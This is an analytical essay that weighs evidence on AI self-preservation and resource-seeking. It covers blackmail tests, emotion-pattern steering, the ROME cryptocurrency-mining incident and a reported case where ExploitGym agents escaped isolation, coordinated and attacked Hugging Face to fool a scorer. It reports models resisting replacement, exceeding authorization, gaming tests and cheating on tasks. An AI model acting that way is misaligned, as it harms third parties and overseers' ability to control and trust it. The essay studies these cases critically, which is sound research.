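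Adding a sentence that told GPT-4o it was a player in a simulation game reduced its attack rate to 16.7 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami think this suggests that the original attacks reflected "genuine survival instincts". But the drop fits imitation at least as well, because the sentence changes the kind of story the model is in but not the rules or the danger. The result is also uncertain, because all the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, attacks fell from five in six to one in six, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

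In a second experiment, agents were told to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o did so in every trial when the route was safe, but in only 33.3 per cent of trials when the route crossed poison and the instructions warned that stepping on it would soon kill the agent. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the same drop. Avoiding the poison could be self-preservation, but it could also serve the task, since a dead agent can't collect treasure, and some models may have taken the warning as an instruction to stay away. A version in which the agent was sure to reach the treasure before dying would be easier to interpret.

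In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked another agent to get energy in half its trials. In the other, it crossed the poison in every trial when told to fetch the treasure. A drive should hold across many situations, so this inconsistency makes a single survival drive less plausible.

The prompts also encouraged the agents to write like living things. Each prompt gave the agent's age as "steps survived", listed its parent and descendants, and included an instruction to describe its thoughts and feelings. An example prompt listed "reproduce" as one of six actions, so even a program choosing at random would sometimes reproduce when it had enough energy. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival.

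### How much imitation explains

Kutasov and colleagues looked for the cause of the blackmail in Claude's training. They considered three possibilities: that safety training had accidentally rewarded it, that it had spread from other training, or that safety training had left a gap. They favour the third. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. They think the model, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go.

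Two of their experiments support this. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as we would expect if safety training had attached good behaviour to one character. They also trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well, none specifically about blackmail, and it behaved harmfully less often. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's principles reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

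This shows that stories can change the behaviour, but not that stories caused it. The new stories also taught the model better values and ways of making decisions, which could outweigh a tendency from any source. In another experiment, the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. The average rate of misbehaviour in three tests fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent, although a lack of such conversations is unlikely to have caused the original misbehaviour.

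The case for ruling out reinforcement learning as the cause is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, so this stage was probably not responsible. But their experiment used training tasks intended to make the model harmless. Long coding tasks that reward a model for getting past obstacles could have a different effect, and the researchers did not test those separately.

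Developers could test the imitation explanation directly by pretraining two models on the same text, except that one model's text would leave out stories about machines that resist their makers. If both models then received the same later training and only the one trained on the stories resisted shutdown, that would be strong evidence for imitation. Equal resistance would count against the influence of those stories, though the models might still be imitating human fear of death, which would be much harder to remove from the text. A cheaper experiment could keep the danger and the task the same but rewrite the prompt as a dull technical report. Resistance should drop sharply if the model is imitating and change little if it is reasoning about the task.

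Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) tracked activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the blackmail test. Researchers first had the model write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. During the test, the pattern for "desperate" grew stronger as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and chose blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary email.

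The researchers also changed the strength of the patterns artificially. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of tests. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, while strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. The patterns came from pretraining, and later training changed when they became active. So something the model learned from human writing can influence whether it protects itself, regardless of whether it feels anything.

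That supports imitation, but of something more general than a plot. The "desperate" pattern also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, although those tasks involved no threat of shutdown. The pattern seems to push the model towards drastic solutions under pressure, such as avoiding shutdown. Reasoning could also be involved, since a model may work out that shutdown would end its task and then respond to that conclusion as a desperate person would.

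Later Claude models rarely show the original behaviour. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment test. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did so partly because Anthropic had trained them on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. A score of zero on a test that resembles a model's training therefore doesn't show that the model would accept shutdown in other situations.

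### Which self a model preserves

An animal that dies loses its body, its memories and its chance to breed at once, but a language model can lose the corresponding things separately. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes a growing body of work on whether an AI's identity belongs to the model, to one running instance of it, or to a persona it adopts. Tests of self-preservation differ in what they threaten.

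| What might be preserved | What would end it | Where a test threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | deleting every copy, or changing them by training | Google DeepMind's threat to wipe and replace the model |
| A running copy | stopping the program | the shutdown during mathematics problems |
| A character | a new prompt, or training that changes the persona | the upgrade scenarios and the foraging agents |
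| A goal | replacement by a system that pursues something else | the goal conflicts in Anthropic's office scenarios |

In an upgrade scenario, the prompt assigns Qwen3 a role and some invented scores. When Qwen3 argues for keeping "its" system, it is protecting a character that the prompt created, and no copy of Qwen3 is at risk.

The self-preservation rate also depended on how the prompt described the successor. When the prompt called the replacement a fine-tuned version of the old system, the rate fell from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent for Qwen3-30B Instruct and from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent for the Thinking version, though the Thinking version's results varied a lot between runs. When the prompt mentioned a competitor, both rates rose by about five points. When the prompt used real product names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5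 in only 27 per cent. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether this preference came from what the model had read about product families or from deliberate training.

*Eigenism* (2026), an essay on ethics for people and AI, argues that an AI's identity is a matter of degree, so a system could care about others in proportion to how closely they resemble it. The Gemini result is consistent with this idea, but also with ordinary brand loyalty. Concern for similar systems, if it exists, could make a model more willing to accept a similar successor and to protect other models from people.

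Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing human concern for the survival of loved ones or strangers, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires a model to care about its own survival, so a model's refusal to shut down another model, even a copy of itself, is not always self-preservation.

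Each update changes the weights, and each running copy stops when its attempt ends, so training carries forward a pattern of behaviour. There is no direct reason for reward to favour protecting one exact set of weights. A model that tried to protect its weights would more likely have learned about them from text, or reasoned that its goal depended on them. To find out whether a model protects its running copy, its weights or its character's goal, researchers could threaten them one at a time. They could stop the running copy but keep the weights, delete the weights after the copy has finished its work, or keep both but train the character to pursue a different goal.

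## Incidents in which agents took resources or access nobody gave them

In two cases reported since December 2025, agents took computing power or access that nobody had given them. Both cases bear on whether training can produce a drive to gather resources, though neither began with a threat of shutdown. Incidents show how agents behave when nobody is trying to provoke them, whereas in an experiment researchers choose what to threaten and what the agent can do about it.

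### Cryptocurrency mining during training

ROME is a language model with 30 billion weights, which teams linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained to carry out long programming tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' paper, reports that the agent used training processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer. No prompt had asked for this, and the tasks did not require it. The developers investigated after a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. They first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred across several runs, and logs showed that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

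ROME got a positive reward only when an attempt passed every unit test (a small check that the code works). Mining cryptocurrency can't make a program pass its tests, so it could not have raised the reward directly.

A useless action can receive credit by accident. ROME's training method divides each attempt into chunks, most of which end when the agent uses a tool, and gives later chunks more of the final reward. With a discount of 0.9 per chunk, starting a miner five chunks before the end of a successful attempt would receive 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the reward. If attempts with mining succeed as often as attempts without it, training will not strengthen mining on average, though mining could become more common for a while by luck. The developers could check whether the two success rates differ.

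*Let It Flow* calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which could mean several things. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked them to instrumental convergence. A LessWrong post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, went further, claiming that the agent had concluded that money would help with its task. Commenters objected that the developers had reported no such reasoning. One pointed out that the incident appears in *Let It Flow*'s section on preparing data, not the one on reinforcement learning. The agent responsible may therefore have been one of the larger models that produced examples for ROME to learn from, in which case ROME's reward would not explain the mining.

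Another commenter quoted a later statement, attributed to Alibaba, that gives a more mundane explanation for the mining. It says that a model had to investigate why a server's processor was unusually busy, and that it simulated a miner to create a suspicious process. It also says that everything happened inside an isolated test environment, whereas *Let It Flow* describes behaviour outside the intended environment. The two accounts may concern different episodes, since the paper describes several kinds of violation over multiple runs.

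If the statement is right, the miner was part of a staged scenario and had nothing to do with gathering resources. A drive would be more plausible if the agent had mined during many unrelated tasks, or had tried to keep and spend the proceeds. Without the logs, we can't tell whether it did either.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents got around controls meant to keep them offline and apart from one another. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face,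 a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the message board, days before the attack. They had also read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. So they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, instead described the goal as stealing test solutions. METR had a language model classify the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack, and most expressed more than one.

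| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

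None of these categories is about keeping an agent running. The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials come closest to showing a drive for resources. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents stopped considering their own tasks and pursued whatever access might be useful to the group. We would expect this from instrumental convergence, but ExploitGym tests agents on breaking into software, so they were already looking for access.

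The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the flags. They could have passed just by submitting them, so the attack did not raise their scores. Succeeding in the attack could not have reinforced the behaviour either, since this was a test and not training. The agents must have acquired the tendency in earlier training or worked out that the attack might help them pass.

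### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that, as the run went on, agents searched more often for hidden files and grading code, and tested the limits of their tools. OpenAI says training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have contributed to the attack. One agent that was supposed to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. This fits Palisade's suggestion that training rewards models for getting around obstacles.

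Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during the run. OpenAI believes it began as a generalisation from tasks in which models were supposed to work together. This is plausible, but the increase alone doesn't show which tasks caused it.

Tasks that the agents could not solve honestly also contributed heavily to the incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a previously solved one.

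This pattern suggests that the agents were looking for a way to pass. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so an agent that wanted to keep running would have had a reason to delay submitting on easy tasks too. But the ratio probably exaggerates the difference, since agents with easy tasks may have finished before they found the message board.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. It therefore seems to depend heavily on the setting, unlike a drive. But the usual instructions might only suppress the tendency, and it could return in a setting OpenAI did not test.

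### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents volunteered to let the group use their runs to test ways of fooling the scorer, although a failed test could ruin their task or permanently crash their run. One agent approved such a test on the condition that the volunteer "accept permadeath". Another volunteer announced its experiment but never reported back, and its transcript ends immediately afterwards.

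This is weaker evidence against a drive to survive than it seems, because most volunteers had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets. Many volunteers also thought they had already failed, because they had seen their flag in a way they expected the scorer to penalise.

The most informative volunteer still had a very large budget, although it too expected to fail. It hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This agent apparently valued its remaining time only as a way to pass, since an agent that valued running for its own sake would have had a reason to keep that time even with no chance of passing.

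An agent with better prospects, by contrast, called off one of the group's risky experiments, which it had proposed and prepared to run on itself. It did so shortly before submitting its answer, after estimating that the experiment might have a more than 20 per cent chance of spoiling its task.

The agent that started the message board also behaved as if the task mattered more than its own run. When a newer agent arrived with the same task and a larger budget, the older agent passed on its notes so that the newer one could take over the research. In Anthropic's simulated office, by contrast, models had resorted to blackmail even when their replacement had the same goals.

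These cases are evidence that the agents treated staying in operation as an instrumental goal, at least in this setting. Only individual runs were at stake, not the model's weights, and hundreds of other copies carried on when one stopped. Bostrom's point that software agents may have little need to preserve a particular copy applies here.

Agents also helped others whose tasks had nothing to do with their own, so the pursuit of a passing score doesn't explain everything either. Natural selection can favour sacrifice for relatives because they share genes, and copies of a model share all their weights. But if training scores each attempt separately, it discourages such sacrifice, because an attempt that fails while helping others gets no reward. Training can favour sacrifice if a whole group shares one reward, so it would help to know how OpenAI distributed reward in its training on cooperative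 tasks.

The agents may also have been following instructions, or imitating how people behave in teams. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because nobody had authorised it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as though it now had permission.

### Whether the agents did what they were asked

*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) collected experts' reactions in July, before OpenAI and METR published their reports. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thought the agent had simply cheated rather than gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed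 malicious goals of its own.

The later reports support Woodward's account of where the goal came from, since the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them. But the agents broke OpenAI's instructions, which allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents often acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, and one wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". A few refused to take part, but METR found that over 90 per cent of the agents already established on the message board joined in.

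These agents tried to make an impossible task look solved. An agent that wanted to do the assigned task would have reported that it was impossible, so their goal was closer to getting a passing score than to doing the work the score was meant to measure. An agent with such a goal can cause serious harm even if it has no wish to survive.

### What incidents cannot show

Two incidents are a very small sample. The second involved 700 attackers, but they were mostly copies of one model and read the same messages, so they don't count as 700 independent cases.

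Neither incident had a control group. OpenAI would have to run the same model on solvable and impossible tasks, with and without a message board, to find out whether impossible tasks caused the attack. It would need a second model that had never been rewarded for cheating to find out whether training caused it. OpenAI's later test is useful, but it compares different software and instructions rather than models with different training.

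Most of what we know also comes from the developers, who have reputations to protect. METR's report is more independent, but OpenAI could remove confidential information and set the report's scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training. METR could not question the research model, and METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though copies of Sol had joined the attack.

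METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator access to a cluster that supported the company's virtual machines. They would then have had a much better opportunity to prolong their own runs than during the period METR studied, so METR's findings can't rule out that some tried.

Reported incidents are also a biased sample of what agents do. ROME's developers investigated because a firewall raised an alarm, and an agent that simply lets its run end does not trigger one. Even alarming behaviour can be overlooked. OpenAI staff saw an agent using a message board in late May, but those handling a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. The description of ROME's mining had been public since December 2025, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining,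 researchers say*, but outlets such as Axios, in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), did not report it until March.

Incident databases inherit these gaps and can add errors. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) has an AI-written summary, and its explanation of why the case qualifies cites an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit about a chatbot. Counting such entries would not establish how often agents take resources, let alone how often they have the chance but don't.
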